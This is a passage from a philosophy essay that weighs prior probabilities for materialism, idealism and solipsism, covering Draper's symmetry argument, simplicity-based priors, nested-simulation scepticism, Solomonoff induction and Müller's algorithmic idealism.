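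This is a good reply to someone who relies on a bare intuition, particularly when other people have the opposite one. But Hume's point doesn't by itself make the probabilities equal. If nobody can know in advance which way the causation runs, a person might give both directions the same probability or refuse to give any. Robin Le Poidevin, who finds no firm basis for ranking theism and atheism before the evidence, could presumably say the same here. Draper needs some form of the principle of indifference to get from "nobody can tell" to "equally probable". The principle is most plausible in cases like this, where two options differ only in their order, but the argument still depends on it.

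### Wilson's objection

Wilson (2020), in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, accepts Draper's criteria for the sake of argument and denies that they establish a tie. The objection concerns what each hypothesis treats as *fundamental*, meaning what exists without depending on anything else. In outline:

1. Intrinsic probability depends on modesty and coherence.
2. Source physicalism treats something physical as fundamental, and source idealism treats something mental as fundamental.
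3. A hypothesis may be less modest or less parsimonious because of what it treats as fundamental.
4. So source physicalism and source idealism may differ in intrinsic probability, even if they agree about which things exist.
5. Draper therefore has more work to do before he can treat them as equally probable.

The way scientists count a theory's commitments gives the third step some support. As Miller notes, a theory with thousands of animal species isn't extravagant if they are all made of a few kinds of particle. Extravagance depends on how many kinds of thing the theory leaves without a deeper explanation. Draper's claim that the two hypotheses have the same commitments is true if we count everything that exists, since both include rocks and headaches. But the hypotheses differ about what is fundamental, since source physicalism includes no minds at that level and source idealism includes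 no matter.

It isn't obvious which list is more extravagant. The biologist Richard Dawkins argues that a mind capable of designing a universe would have to be extraordinarily complex. Miller answers that much of a brain's complexity is physical and that a mind without a body would lack it, but he allows that such a mind might still have many parts. A physical source, meanwhile, might need several kinds of particle and a set of precise constants. Both comparisons involve detailed versions of the hypotheses, whereas Draper's definitions mention neither a designer nor particles.

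The symmetry depends on "physical" and "mental" being equally specific terms, which Draper's definitions don't guarantee. If "physical" means "not mental", source physicalism is only the claim that the source of minds lacked a certain feature, and there may be vastly more ways to lack that feature than to have it. Source physicalism would then be the more modest hypothesis, and it would also include much of otherism, such as the view that mind and matter both come from something neutral. If "physical" means "the sort of thing physics describes", source physicalism is more specific and loses this advantage.

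Wilson concludes only that giving the two hypotheses equal probabilities needs more defence, and a defender might reply that nobody has shown either to be more modest. But this reply changes the argument, because Draper listed positive respects in which the two are alike, as we might examine a die and find its faces the same. Someone who gives them equal probabilities because she can't tell which is more modest is more like the stranger guessing about the die in the shoebox.

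A modest difference between source physicalism and source idealism would change their probabilities only slightly. If source physicalism is twice as probable as source idealism and they still share 0.8, they get about 0.53 and 0.27. No evidence from experience could close the gap between versions that predict the same experiences.

### From sources to materialism, idealism and solipsism

Even if source physicalism and source idealism are equally probable, materialism and idealism might not be. Draper's two hypotheses are about where minds and matter came from, whereas materialism and idealism are about what they are. A dualist who thinks that the first brains caused immaterial minds to exist is a source physicalist but not a materialist.

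Suppose dualism of this sort gets half of source physicalism's 0.4. Materialism then gets at most 0.2. If dualism also gets half of source idealism's 0.4, the kinds of idealism on that side get 0.2 as well, and the symmetry holds. But Draper's argument doesn't require dualism's share to be the same on both sides. Hume's point is about causes, whereas the claim that matter could never *be* an experience is about identity. A philosopher might accept that brains cause pain and still think it very improbable that pain is a brain process. If she therefore gives dualism three quarters of source physicalism's probability, materialism falls to 0.1 while idealism keeps its 0.2.

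Some idealists aren't source idealists either. If an electron is a tiny subject, or the physical universe is a cosmic mind seen from within, the mental world didn't exist before the physical one. These idealists belong under otherism, unless they add that the mind existed first and took on its physical structure later. In the example, their views share a probability of 0.2 with neutral monism and with forms of dualism in which mind and matter are both eternal. Chalmers considers the cosmic version the most promising form of idealism, so the symmetry may not apply to the strongest form.

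An earlier version of Draper's definitions fits better. According to the philosophical blog post *Draper on God and Evil Part One* (2011), he once defined naturalism as the view that the physical world has "ontological priority" over the mental world, so that we can explain the mental in terms of the physical, and supernaturalism as the reverse. An idealist who thinks electrons are tiny subjects could accept that the mental has priority in this sense, even though it didn't come first in time. But Hume's point about causes doesn't show that nobody can judge this kind of priority in advance, so Draper's main defence of the symmetry doesn't work for the earlier definitions.

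Neither hypothesis in the pair corresponds to solipsism. On the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia, solipsism seems to fall under otherism, because a solipsist doesn't believe in a physical world that minds could have caused. In his reply to Welty, Draper defined source idealism more broadly, as the view that the mental world existed before *any* physical world and caused any physical world that exists. He compares this to a sign saying that any trespassers will be shot, which doesn't imply that there are trespassers. On this definition, solipsism is an extreme kind of source idealism. The symmetry then implies that solipsism can't be more probable than source idealism as a whole, though few people would have disputed that.

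To find solipsism's probability by symmetry, we would need the probability of its physical counterpart, which would be something like the hypothesis that nothing exists except a single stream of physical events. The two hypotheses might be equally probable before any evidence, but nobody has a probability for the physical one either. We can't use materialism instead, because materialists believe in a whole universe of matter. Its counterpart is closer to an idealism with a whole universe of minds.

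Miller's account of the argument makes it even less useful against the solipsist. He describes Draper as starting from the very general fact that there are physical states and mental states, then asking which came from which. A solipsist would not accept that there are any physical states, so on this reading Draper rules out solipsism before assigning any probabilities.

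## Prior probabilities from simplicity

Symmetry can't give solipsism a probability, because the solipsist believes in only one stream of experience, while the materialist believes in a whole universe. Many philosophers would say this difference in size affects the probabilities, since they think a simpler hypothesis is more probable, other things being equal. Russell used this idea against solipsism in 1912, when he called the hypothesis that life is a dream less simple than the common-sense one.

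Schwitzgebel and Moore find it odd that Russell considers the common-sense hypothesis simpler than solipsism. The common-sense world contains billions of people, many more artifacts, and far more natural objects still, all arranged in complex patterns that nobody can predict. A single mind seems simpler. Russell could answer that he meant how simply each hypothesis accounts for experience, not how much it contains. So a person has to decide which kind of simplicity to measure before using it to set a prior.

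### What to count

Brenner's *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* lists several ways to measure a theory's simplicity. We could count the things the theory says exist, the kinds of thing, its laws, or its claims in general.

If we count things, solipsism wins easily. The materialist also accepts that I have a stream of experience, and then adds everything else.

David Lewis thought that adding things to a theory makes it less simple only if they are of new kinds. On his view, a theory that includes one person is no simpler than a theory that includes eight billion. This helps materialism, but not enough, because solipsism still seems to include fewer kinds of thing. It includes colours, sounds, pains and thoughts, while materialism includes all of these and also volcanoes and galaxies.

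Jonathan Schaffer has proposed that we count only what is fundamental when judging a theory's simplicity. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, contrast his rule, the "Laser", with Ockham's Razor, the rule against multiplying entities without necessity. Everything a theory includes counts against it under the Razor, but things that derive from something more basic don't count under the Laser. Suppose a chemist believes in about a hundred elements, and a physicist then discovers that every element consists of protons, neutrons and electrons. The discovery adds three particles to the hundred elements under the Razor, but reduces the count from a hundred to three under the Laser, which is closer to how most scientists would see it.

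Materialism does much better if, like Schaffer, we count only fundamental things. Cats and galaxies are then left out, and what remains is a short list of particles or fields. Solipsism may even do worse than materialism. The redness of a tomato and the smell of coffee don't appear to be combinations of anything simpler, and the solipsist has nothing outside experience from which to derive them. If each such quality is fundamental, her list is very long. If experiences are brain processes, the materialist can derive them all from the particles or fields already on her list.

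There is a probabilistic argument that derivative things don't count against a theory. If a certain arrangement of particles is necessarily a cat, then "the particles are so arranged, and there is a cat" is exactly as probable as "the particles are so arranged". But this doesn't show that the cat makes no difference to the theory's probability. If there is something improbable about cats, the probability of the particle arrangement already reflects it. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reject Schaffer's case for the Laser, and a solipsist can reject it too.

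If we count laws, solipsism loses whatever advantage it had, because the solipsist's "as if" law relies on all of the materialist's physics.

The solipsist therefore posits fewer things but no fewer laws, and nobody knows how to weigh the number of things against the number of laws. Brenner compares this to Lewis's view that every possible world exists and is as real as ours. Lewis posited an enormous number of things but needed fewer basic concepts, and he thought this benefit justified the extra things. Brenner doesn't see how anyone could check whether it does. He thinks we can rank two theories by simplicity when one only removes something from the other, but the solipsist who removes the physical world has to add an "as if" law in its place.

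### Simplicity as claiming less

Draper calls one kind of simplicity modesty. A theory that claims both A and B can be no more probable than a theory that claims only A, so we can rank the two without deciding how much weight to give simplicity. Brenner regards this as the uncontroversial case.

The materialist accepts my experience and a world, while the solipsist accepts only my experience. This doesn't make solipsism more probable, because the solipsist also claims that there is nothing else. The theory that my stream of experience exists, which leaves open whether anything else does, is more probable than either solipsism or materialism, but that doesn't help us compare the two.

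Brenner borrows Elliott Sober's distinction between the "razor of silence", the principle that we shouldn't believe in things we don't need, and the "razor of denial", the principle that we should believe they don't exist. An appeal to claiming less supports only the razor of silence. A person who applies that razor to everything outside her experience becomes an agnostic about the external world. To become a solipsist, she needs the razor of denial, which requires a different argument.

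### Two reasons to expect simple truths

In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) asks why a theory's simplicity should be evidence that it is true, and not just a convenience for the people who use it. Two of the arguments he examines concern prior probabilities.

One starts from the fact that complexity has a minimum and no maximum. A theory can't include fewer than zero things, but for any number of things it includes, another theory could include more. Suppose we can grade complexity as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let C1 be the claim that the true theory has complexity 1, C2 the claim that it has complexity 2, and so on for ever. Exactly one of these claims is true, so

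P(C1) + P(C2) + P(C3) + … = 1

The probabilities can't all be equal. If each were 0.001, the first two thousand would add up to 2. They have to shrink as complexity increases, for instance by halving each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on).

Huemer acknowledges that this only shows that the probabilities must eventually approach zero, and that they could rise first. A person could give 0.1 to C1, 0.2 to C2 and 0.4 to C3, and divide the remaining 0.3 among the rest in decreasing amounts. Huemer objects that she has no reason to single out the third grade of complexity. To avoid an arbitrary peak, she should let the probabilities fall from the beginning.

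The other argument allows every grade of complexity to be equally probable. Its premise is that complex theories outnumber simple ones, because each additional thing could have various natures, and each combination of natures is a separate theory. In an example that Bradley adapts from Huemer, the simple theories together get a probability of 1/2, and so do the complex theories. If there are three simple theories and five complex ones, each simple theory gets 1/6 and each complex theory gets 1/10.

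A person can accept this argument and still believe that the world is probably complex. If she divides a probability of 0.8 equally among a thousand complex theories and the remaining 0.2 equally among the three simple ones, each complex theory gets 0.0008 and each simple one gets about 0.07. Huemer points out that people often overlook this and assume that anyone who favours simple theories must think nature is simple.

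Huemer's own favourite explanation of why simplicity matters appeals to how probable a theory makes the evidence, not to the theory's prior probability. Suppose your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. You would blame a power failure rather than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, because a power failure guarantees that they go off together, while the other explanation makes it a coincidence. Now suppose you come home after six months and find both of them off. The power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it is now the worse one. Power failures are usually short, so one would have had to start just before you arrived, whereas bulbs and computers have plenty of time to fail in six months. Huemer concludes that simplicity had no weight of its own in either case, and that all that mattered was how probable each explanation made the evidence.

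If he is right, Ockham's Razor succeeds in most everyday cases because the simpler hypothesis gives the evidence a higher likelihood. Those successes can't help us choose between materialism and a solipsism tailored to give the evidence the same likelihood, except through the prior probability that solipsism loses by being tailored.

### Worlds inside worlds

Bradley asks how far the two arguments about priors support the real-world hypothesis against its sceptical rivals. To apply the argument about minimum complexity, Bradley needs an infinite series of hypotheses with a first member, and builds one out of simulations.

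Bradley assigns complexity level 1 to a world where nobody ever has enough computing power to simulate a convincing world. If a scientist simulates one, with people in it who take it for reality, the level is 2. If the simulated people build a simulation of their own, the level is 3. Two scientists who run separate simulations still make only level 2, because Bradley counts how deeply the simulations are nested. Other sceptical scenarios can be nested in the same way. A person can dream that she is dreaming, and a demon who deceives me may be the victim of a greater demon. Even the scenario of a brain formed by a random fluctuation of particles can be nested, because a whole laboratory could form by chance, containing a deluded scientist who keeps a brain in a vat.

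If we avoid arbitrary peaks, level 1 gets the highest prior. Bradley assumes that people are deceived only if they live in simulations, so at level 1 nobody is deceived and my experience comes from a world that is roughly as it appears.

Bradley thinks this support for the real world is genuine but very small. Because there are infinitely many levels, the difference in probability between the first and the second seems vanishingly small, and the levels with simulations are together more probable than level 1. But an infinite number of levels doesn't imply this. The table shows three ways the probabilities could decrease from level to level, all equally consistent with the argument.

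| Probability of each level, compared with the one before | Level 1 | Level 2 | All levels above 1 | Chance that I am not in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 0.007 |

In the top row, the real-world hypothesis is twice as probable as the hypothesis that there is exactly one layer of simulation, so the difference is not negligible. In the bottom row, the two are almost equally probable, and the sceptical hypotheses together have nearly all the probability. The argument requires only that the probabilities fall, and gives no reason to prefer one rate to another. "Small" therefore fairly describes what Bradley has proved, but it isn't an estimate of how probable the real-world hypothesis is.

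The last column isn't in Bradley's paper. It accounts for the people in a world with simulations who live outside them. If a world has three levels and I am equally likely to be in any of them, I have a one-in-three chance of being in the real one. This slightly raises the probability of the real-world hypothesis. If simulated people far outnumbered the rest, as Bostrom supposes in his argument, the increase would be almost zero, and the last column would be close to the column for level 1.

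The argument about numbers of theories gives a similar result. Suppose levels 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2, and consider whether Newton's laws hold. Level 1 has one universe, so there are two possibilities, each with a probability of 1/4. Level 2 has two universes, and the laws may hold in both, in neither, only in the outer one or only in the inner one, so each possibility has a probability of 1/8. Any fully described world without a simulation is therefore more probable than any fully described world with one. But each level still has a probability of 1/2, as Bradley acknowledges. Someone who only wants to know whether she is deceived therefore learns nothing from the argument.

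Bradley also uses the two arguments to explain why we prefer common causes, as the scientist in Reichenbach's cube does when he infers that one bird casts both shadows. The number of things outside the cube has a minimum and no maximum, so one bird has a higher prior than two. One unseen thing may also be alive or not, which makes two possibilities at 1/4 each, while two unseen things make four combinations at 1/8 each. The match between the shadows matters only because a single bird could hardly cast one shadow that moves in a circle and another that moves in a straight line. Bradley doesn't rely on the match being improbable, since any exact pair of paths is improbable.

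These arguments favour the single bird by about two to one, whereas seeing the wings match for twenty seconds favoured it by about a million to one. With only priors of this sort, the scientist should think one bird more likely than two, but he should not be at all confident that there is only one.

### What the arguments do for the solipsist

Bradley's series compares the real world with simulations of it, which include everything in the real world and more. Under solipsism, by contrast, there is no scientist, computer or second universe. If we rank hypotheses by how many layers of reality lie behind my experience, the real-world hypothesis has one layer and solipsism has none. The reasoning that makes a single universe more probable than a universe with a simulation in it then makes solipsism more probable than either. A materialist who uses this argument against the brain in a vat has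 to explain why it does not also favor solipsism over materialism.

She could say that the number of layers or things isn't the right measure, and that solipsism needs complicated laws. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the measure that Bradley's argument relies on. She could also cite Bradley's footnote on an unpublished paper by di Bella, who uses a related argument to conclude that we should be much more confident of complex hypotheses than of simple ones. Di Bella holds that nobody should be more than 99.99999% confident of a claim without an overwhelmingly strong argument for it. Bradley disagrees, and thinks that even before looking at any evidence or argument, we should be more confident than this that the world doesn't consist entirely of a one-legged giant. A world that contains only a giant is about as small as the solipsist's. If its prior is below one in ten million,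 then a hypothesis can include only one thing and still be extremely improbable.

The solipsist may reply that the giant is an oddly specific creature, while solipsism covers every possible stream of experience. This is true, and it brings in the second argument, about numbers of theories. A material world has far more details to fill in than a stream of experience does, so each complete description of a material world should get a much smaller share of the prior probability. But this doesn't make solipsism as a whole more probable. Suppose that my experience could take any of ten courses, and that solipsism and materialism each have a prior of 1/2. Solipsism has ten versions, one for each course, with a prior of 1/20 each. Suppose that materialism has a hundred versions, ten for each course, with a prior of 1/200 each. Whatever I experience, one version of solipsism and ten versions of materialism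 will fit it. Those ten versions have a combined prior of 1/20, the same as the one version of solipsism, so the two views remain equally probable.

The numbers are equal only because I assumed that the material worlds are spread evenly over the courses of experience. The argument about order in experience is about whether they are, so simplicity, measured by the number of versions, adds nothing to that argument.

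### Whether simplicity counts in metaphysics

All of this assumes that simplicity is a guide to truth in metaphysics as well as in science. Huemer denies that it is, at least in the disputes he examines. Scientists have a long record of success with simple theories, but philosophers have no comparable record, since they still disagree about almost everything. The argument from minimum complexity works for planets, because an astronomer who posits one new planet could have posited two, three or any larger number. Materialism and dualism don't belong to a series like that. Both sides accept mental states and physical states but disagree about how they are related. Huemer counts four main answers: materialism, dualism, idealism and neutral monism.

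The argument from numbers of theories gives an even stranger result. Three of the four theories posit one basic kind of thing, and dualism posits two. If the one-kind and two-kind groups each get a probability of 1/2, dualism gets 1/2 while materialism, idealism and neutral monism get 1/6 each. Huemer thinks any way of grouping the theories is too arbitrary to yield a probability, so he isn't recommending dualism.

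Bradley hopes to show that simplicity has a use in philosophy, and has applied the same strategy to the philosophy of mind. A defender of simplicity can argue that Huemer counted only the theories of mind that philosophers now take seriously, whereas a prior should cover every theory that might have been true. If there are four conceivable kinds of basic substance, there are four theories with one kind and six with two. If each group gets half the total probability, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12. With five kinds, the figures are 1/10 and 1/20. As the number of kinds grows, each one-kind theory becomes more probable relative to each two-kind theory, but materialism's prior falls. With a hundred conceivable kinds, materialism and idealism would each get 1/200.

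Uriah Kriegel goes further than Huemer in *The Epistemological Challenge of Revisionary Metaphysics* (2013), arguing that evidence, intuition and theoretical virtues such as simplicity fail to show that a metaphysical theory that revises common sense is more likely to be true than its competitors. According to Brenner, Kriegel complains that people who appeal to simplicity assume without any basis that the world is fairly simple. He also asks for an objective way to measure the simplicity of a metaphysical theory. And he thinks scientists use only the razor of silence, meaning that when they posit five entities and not thirty-one, they don't deny that the other twenty-six exist.

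Brenner answers that the first two complaints apply equally to science, and that the third is false. Biologists, for example, reject the idea that life on Earth had several unrelated origins, rather than merely declining to assert it, largely because a single common ancestor explains the traits living things share more simply. Huemer's point about the numbers of theories also weakens the first complaint, since a person can prefer each simple theory to each complex one without presupposing that the world is simple.

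M. B. Willard considers several justifications for preferring simple theories in science and concludes that none carries over to metaphysics. Brenner replies that they don't work in science either. One justification is that simple theories have a better record of predicting what happens. But for any set of observations, infinitely many complicated theories predict them perfectly, and anyone can rescue a refuted theory by adding that "sneaky gremlins" make it look false. Those theories have a perfect record too. We ignore them because they are so complicated, so the argument assumes the preference for simplicity that it was supposed to justify.

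Another justification comes from the discovery of the neutrino. In the 1930s, physicists found that some energy and half a unit of spin went missing when certain atoms decayed, and they proposed that one unseen particle carried both away. Two particles with a quarter of a unit each would have accounted for the loss equally well, but then physicists would have had to explain why no experiment ever found just a quarter of a unit missing. So the simpler theory seems to explain more. Brenner answers that a law might require the particles to come in pairs, and that we dismiss such a law only because it makes the theory more complicated.

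Brenner concludes that it is arbitrary to trust simplicity in science and not in metaphysics, but he knows of no good argument for trusting it in either, except when the simpler theory is simpler because it claims less. He suspects that nothing more basic justifies this trust, and that anyone who gave it up would have to become a sceptic about induction, other minds and the external world. This defence is weaker than it may look, because a solipsist can accept simplicity and say that her hypothesis is the simplest. She can't reject simplicity altogether if she expects the sun to rise tomorrow, since that expectation relies on it too.

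McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, offers a principled difference between science and philosophy that Brenner says is missing. Scientific measurements contain random errors. A wiggly curve that passes through every data point fits the errors as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points worse than a smooth curve does. McIntyre accepts that this gives scientists strong evidence for preferring simple models. But philosophers' data are largely intuitions, whose errors tend to be in the same direction, like those of a clock that is always ten minutes slow. If people find it incredible that matter could feel pain because of some quirk of the human mind, choosing the simplest theory that fits their intuitions won't reveal or correct the quirk. The scientific argument also concerns which model will predict new data better, and tailored versions of materialism and solipsism will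 always predict the same data.

Others doubt the link between simplicity and probability in general. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues that the simpler of two theories is not always more probable, other things being equal. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that Sober, like Huemer, reached a negative conclusion about appeals to simplicity in philosophy, though Brenner reads Sober as accepting some such appeals and rejecting others.

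A metaphysical theory can have a prior between 0 and 1 even if it is necessarily true, because the prior measures what a person knows. Brenner gives the example of the billionth digit of pi. He doesn't know the digit, but he is more confident that it is even than that it is 3, although it couldn't have been different. A person can be uncertain about materialism in the same way, which answers the objection that materialism, if true, is perhaps necessarily true and should therefore have probability 1.

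### Idealism adds no layer

Bradley's arguments count against sceptical hypotheses because those hypotheses include an apparent universe and something further behind it. Idealism doesn't have this structure. For Berkeley, the table I see is the real table, not a copy of a hidden one. An idealist who accepts physics and thinks that electrons consist of experience believes in exactly as many electrons as a materialist does. Both forms of idealism belong at level 1 with materialism, and all three views must share that level's prior. If level 1 gets 0.5, the argument from layers is consistent with 0.4 for materialism and 0.1 for idealism, or the reverse.

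Berkeley thought his idealism was simpler because it removed matter and kept everything that anyone experiences. This argument has some force against dualism, which posits both minds and matter, but materialism also posits only one basic kind of thing. A materialist can object that Berkeley needs God to keep a table in existence while nobody else perceives it. But she needs a physical universe for the same purpose, and it is hard to say whether that is more or less complex than one infinite mind.

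The comparison is closer still for an idealist who accepts physics. The bare claim that physics is true leaves open what electrons are in themselves. The idealist adds that they consist of experience, which makes her theory less probable than the bare claim. This does not favour a materialist who holds that electrons do not consist of experience, because she has also added to the bare claim. The razor of silence removes both additions, leaving belief in physics and no opinion about idealism.

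## Prior probabilities from the length of computer programs

Philosophers who prefer simple theories disagree about whether to count things, kinds of thing or laws. Computer scientists can avoid that choice by writing each hypothesis as a program that prints the observations and counting the digits in the program. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a rule for setting priors, now called Solomonoff induction.

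### Weighing programs

A person who wants to use the rule first records her observations as a string of 0s and 1s. She also needs a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if someone gives it the right instructions. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s too. If she tossed a fair coin to choose each digit she typed, her chance of typing a particular ten-digit program would be 1 in 1,024, and each further digit would halve the chance. Solomonoff used these chances as weights. The prior probability of a string of observations x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

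M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), for every program p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that is just another program in the sum with extra digits at the end. Suppose x is 01010101 and, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three programs print it.

| Program | Length in digits | Weight | Share of the total | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 | 1/1,024 | 86% | 0 |
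| Print 01 four times, then 1 for ever | 13 | 1/8,192 | 11% | 1 |
| Repeat 01010101 for ever | 15 | 1/32,768 | 3% | 0 |

She should be about 89% confident that the next digit is 0. If it is, she can rule out the 13-digit program. The other two programs print identical output, so the odds between them stay at 32 to 1 however long she watches.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a million 0s has a low complexity, because the number one million takes only twenty binary digits to write and the rest of the program is short. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because usually no description is shorter than listing the tosses.

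*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes the method as a very general response to the problem of where priors come from. If the observations come from any process that a computer could imitate, the method's predictions almost certainly converge on the right probabilities.

But no computer can carry out this method. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer could learn to predict every sequence that follows a computable pattern. Someone could then use it to build a sequence in which each digit is one the computer gave a probability of 50% or less. That sequence also follows a computable pattern, but the computer never learns to predict it. So nobody can calculate materialism's prior this way, and people can at most argue about which of two programs is shorter.

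The method also gives no weight to a world that no program could generate, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the assumption that nature is computable. The method might give some weight to Berkeley's idealism, because his God acts by settled rules. It gives none to an idealism in which the cosmic mind acts freely, in a way that no algorithm or coin toss could reproduce.

### Choosing a programming language

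The length of a program depends on the language. Suppose a 100-digit translator lets a computer for language A run programs in language B, and another 100-digit translator does the reverse. Any program in one language can then run on the other language's computer with a translator in front of it. A string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, therefore differs by at most 100 digits between the two languages, which is an example of the *invariance theorem*.

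The difference hardly matters for most purposes. A handicap of 100 digits makes a hypothesis less probable by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. But if the hypothesis gives each new observation twice the probability that its rival does, it makes up the handicap in 100 observations.

No observation can distinguish materialism from a solipsism tailored to match it, so their odds stay where the choice of language puts them. Suppose that in language A the shortest program that calculates a material world and prints my experience has 500 digits, and the shortest that prints my experience directly has 510. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 for materialism. If the lengths are reversed in language B, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for solipsism. The theorem limits this effect because, with these translators, each program's length changes by at most 100 digits, so a lead of more than 200 digits in one language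 can't become a deficit in the other.

But a person can choose a language with a much longer translator. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given string, the difference between two languages "can be literally anything". A solipsist could design a language in which the single digit 1 prints her entire life. The translator from that language into an ordinary one would have to contain all her experiences, but she doesn't need one because she has adopted the new language.

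That language is obviously a cheat. To exclude it, we need a reason to call some languages natural, and there is no mathematical reason to, because every universal language produces a method with the same guarantee of convergence. Less blatant choices are harder to exclude. For example, a language with built-in commands for particles and forces will have short programs for materialism, and one with built-in commands for colours and pains may have short programs for solipsism.

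Defenders of the method often reply that people who start with different languages will converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Neth answers that this doesn't hold in general for the computable approximations that people could use in practice. Convergence also wouldn't help a materialist and a solipsist who already agree about every prediction resolve their disagreement.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the method justifies a preference for short programs. One can define the same family of priors without the fair coin tosses that favour short programs. The predictions are reliable because every computable hypothesis gets *some* weight. In the table above, the person would predict just as well in the long run if the 10-digit program and the 15-digit program swapped weights. So the proof that the method works gives her no reason to prefer the shorter of two programs that print the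 same digits. But that preference is the only part of the method that could help her choose between materialism and its tailored rivals.

### Two readings of one program

Even if everyone agreed on a programming language and on preferring short programs, Solomonoff's method would rank programs, and materialism isn't a program. Suppose the shortest program for my experience calculates how a great many particles move and then prints what I see. A materialist takes the program's variables to stand for pieces of matter. An idealist who accepts physics takes them to stand for experiences, perhaps in a cosmic mind. A solipsist takes them to stand for nothing and believes only in the output. All three have the same program, so its weight can't favour any of them.

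Someone could try to separate the readings by adding a label that the computer ignores, with 0 for "material" and 1 for "mental". Each version is one digit longer than the original, so each gets half the original weight. But this only applies the principle of indifference to labels. A two-digit label could also cover solipsism and neutral monism, and each reading would then get a quarter of the original weight.

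The solipsist's "as if" law already relies on all of the materialist's physics, so the two views may seem equally simple. The materialist might add that believing in particles is slightly more elegant, since everybody is calculating with them anyway.

However, two theories can need equally complex rules for predicting experience and still describe realities that differ in complexity. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, for example, share the same equations but disagree about whether there is one world or a vast number. An idealist can therefore accept that her predictive rules are no simpler than the materialist's and still claim that the reality she describes is simpler. She treats experience as a basic ingredient, while the materialist holds that only a very intricate mechanism produces it.

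The distinction is sound, and it means that program length can't settle the dispute. An idealist who argues that reality is simpler on her view has to go back to counting things or kinds. Her claim is also weaker than it sounds, because calling experience basic doesn't shorten the description of *which* experiences occur, and that description contains most of the complexity.

### Finding the observer

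A program that calculates the motions of particles doesn't thereby output anyone's experience. In Filan's 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains that physicists can write down short, elegant laws for quantum fields, but those laws don't describe what a person will see after turning their head two degrees to the right. The program also needs rules for translating fields into observations, called *bridge rules*, and Kosoy describes this translation as "something monstrous".

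The program also has to specify my location in space and time. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so specifying one of them takes about 268 binary digits, unless something about the place makes it easy to describe. Specifying one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. These digits alone reduce the program's weight by a factor of about 10^98, and the program needs more to specify which brain states go with which experiences.

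None of this favours solipsism by itself, because a solipsist who uses the same program has to include the same digits. Solipsism gets a higher prior probability only if a shorter program can print her experience without first calculating a world, and nobody has found one. A program that just listed her experiences would be far too long, since even an hour of ordinary compressed video takes billions of digits.

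A solipsist can't shorten her program by removing most of the universe either. The method penalises long programs, not long calculations, and a program for a universe full of galaxies only has to specify its laws and starting conditions. A program that calculated only the room she is in would probably need extra instructions, for example to work out how far the candle next door had burned when she came back to it. Under this measure, solipsism therefore gains no prior probability from including so few things, which seems to be its greatest advantage.

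### Müller's algorithmic idealism

For Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the probabilities in Solomonoff's method are degrees of belief. The physicist Markus Müller makes them into a law of nature. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, proposes that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next, with no external world in the background. Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, a paper in *Foundations of Physics*, restates the proposal as two postulates:

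1. At any moment, you are a *self state*, an abstract pattern that includes your current experiences and your memories, conscious or not. Everything there is to say about you at that moment, including what anyone could infer about your past and future, depends on this pattern alone.
2. You will be in another self state next, and which one is a matter of chance. The chance of each is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it, starting from a complete description of your present state.

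In the simplest version, the *bit model*, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s that grows one digit at a time. The chances come from Solomonoff's formula, adjusted to add up to 1. If the three programs in the table were the only ones, an observer in the state 01010101 would have an 89% chance of moving to 010101010.

These chances don't depend on anyone's opinions. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. It has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too stupid to believe anything, because its nervous system may contain traces of the edge.

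On the usual view, my brain is somewhere in the universe, and the laws of physics determine what happens to it and therefore what I experience. For Müller, I am not located anywhere, and my present state alone determines the chances. He nevertheless proves, for the bit model, that something like an external world can appear. Take any world that a computer could simulate, and any observer's place in it that a computer could track. Let μ stand for the probabilities of the experiences that someone in that place would have, and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that generates those probabilities. Then:

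with a chance of at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of what you experience next converge on those given by μ

The proof works because induction extends patterns. If an observer's history happens to look like a typical product of some simple law, her next experiences will probably fit the law too, which makes the pattern still clearer. She can then explain her pain by a brick that fell on her foot, and the explanation will keep working. The chance that the proof guarantees is higher for worlds with shorter programs. The program has to specify her place in the world as well as its laws, so the digits for finding her add to its length here too.

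Critics sometimes object that the theory predicts a dull life, since induction favours simple continuations. Müller replies that simple laws can have complicated results. A very short program can toss a coin a million times, and the resulting string will almost certainly be complex.

In 2017 Müller called the foundation of his theory "solipsistic", and it does seem to offer the solipsist a law she lacked. Unlike her "as if" law, his second postulate leads to orderly experience without mentioning physics. But the theorem sets only a weak lower limit on the probability of such experience. If the shortest program for our world and my place in it has 1,000 digits, the theorem guarantees me a chance of at least 1 in 10^301 of ending up with experiences like these. The guaranteed chances for all the different worlds needn't add up to anything near 1.

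A materialist could also assign credence to possible physical worlds by program length. She would then give our world about the same tiny prior and expect nearly the same experiences as Müller does. A solipsist who adopts his law moves the improbability of our particular world from her prior to her likelihood, so the law gives her no clear advantage.

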